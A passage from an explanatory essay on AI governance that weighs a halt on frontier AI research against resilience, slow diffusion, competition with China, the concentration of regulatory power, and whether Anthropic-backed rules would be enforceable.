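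A halt on frontier research would probably slow this fall in costs, because leading developers find many of the improvements behind it, but wouldn't stop the fall unless it also covered chips and smaller-scale research. So a halt removes the need to revise safeguards in time, but it still has to start before the danger arrives, and researchers have to find a solution before enforcement fails. Hanson sees little reason to expect a solution soon.

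Ending a halt could also be dangerous. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that societies adapt best when AI improves gradually, and that holding back several generations of models would cause a sudden jump once regulators allowed their release. The article is about blocked releases, but computing power that builds up during a pause in training could have the same effect when training resumes. Governments could lift the pause in stages, if they could resist pressure to lift it all at once.

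### Resilience and slow diffusion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for relying less on controlling what developers build and more on resilience. This means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. A developer often can't tell whether a user has good or bad intentions, since the same help may serve both, but others can still protect against misuse. An email company can filter out fraudulent messages however they were written, and a software company can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers find them.

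Their view relies on slow diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through the economy. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products people build with them and from the adoption of those products. Adoption may take decades because organisations have to change how they work, as factories did when they switched to electricity. If this is right, AI methods can advance rapidly without society changing as quickly, and institutions have time to adapt.

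However, harmful uses may spread much faster than useful ones, because criminals don't have to test a system, train staff or settle who is liable before relying on AI, as hospitals do. AI has also spread quickly inside the companies that build it, and slow adoption elsewhere doesn't slow the feedback loop in those companies' research.

Resilience has a different advantage in that many defences don't depend on detecting a dangerous model. Repairing a software flaw stops attackers from exploiting it, whatever model they use. Hugging Face shut the agents out before anyone knew whose they were. This also fits the argument of *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical Breakthrough Journal essay whose two writers claim no expertise in AI. The essay argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than either side of the debate assumes.

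The time needed varies greatly. A company may be able to repair a flaw in days, but preparing hospitals for an engineered pandemic takes years. Thousands of organisations have to take part, though no single one can block the others. Pacing AI development could give people time for the slower preparations. Noah Smith makes this point in his introduction to an essay by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and gives better security around biology laboratories as an example.

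### Competitors and China

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. This is a serious objection to voluntary pacing and a good argument for a law. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had already asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules based on capability.

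An American law would not bind Chinese developers. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. This lead limits how much the United States can slow down without being overtaken. A six-month lead would cover about ten 90-day waits if each wait delayed the next model by 18 days, four if each new model doubled the speed of research, and two if research couldn't continue without the new model, while a halt of several years would use up the whole lead.

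One reason Amodei gives for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz replies that the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks and that there are other ways to hold China back. He asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition depends on China and how much on his belief that developers can build powerful AI safely.

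Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* argues that such an agreement is possible, while acknowledging that people in both countries fear falling behind. But because one side could secretly break the agreement, it would require a great deal of inspection, and capability would keep growing while it was negotiated.

### Power and the cost of delay

Any body that can stop AI development would have great power over the economy. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, opposes a licensing regime for this reason and doubts that one agency could understand the full range of risks. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, worries that control of frontier AI could pass to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" who might entrench their power.

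Neither Ball nor Leicht thinks governments should do nothing, and a few companies already hold much of this power. The objection is also stronger against some alternatives than others. Resilience requires almost no central control, a waiting period requires inspectors with access to a few companies' records, and a lasting worldwide halt might require monitoring computers everywhere.

The harm from delay varies just as much. AI might lead to treatments for serious diseases, so a long halt could mean many more deaths. Rodriguez points out that people could still use existing models during a pause, and that nobody is close to exhausting their uses, which reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. A 90-day wait would do much less harm, since it postpones the next model by less than three weeks in the accelerating example.

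### Whether the rules would have force

Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that it would make a reluctant company do anything. Risk reports have often revealed alarming things, but he thinks a company could easily game a requirement to publish them. Anthropic already writes one framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own decisions. The major developers already test their models, so a law that requires testing changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

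Amodei's plan would let regulators block a model, but he proposes no values for the thresholds, and Anthropic has lobbied for something much weaker. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill the company was promoting in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

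The word "imminent" would have defeated the purpose of an early warning, because officials would have had to wait until the safety margin was almost gone, even if capabilities grew more slowly.

Amodei now says that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, likes the essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation in practice. He suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.
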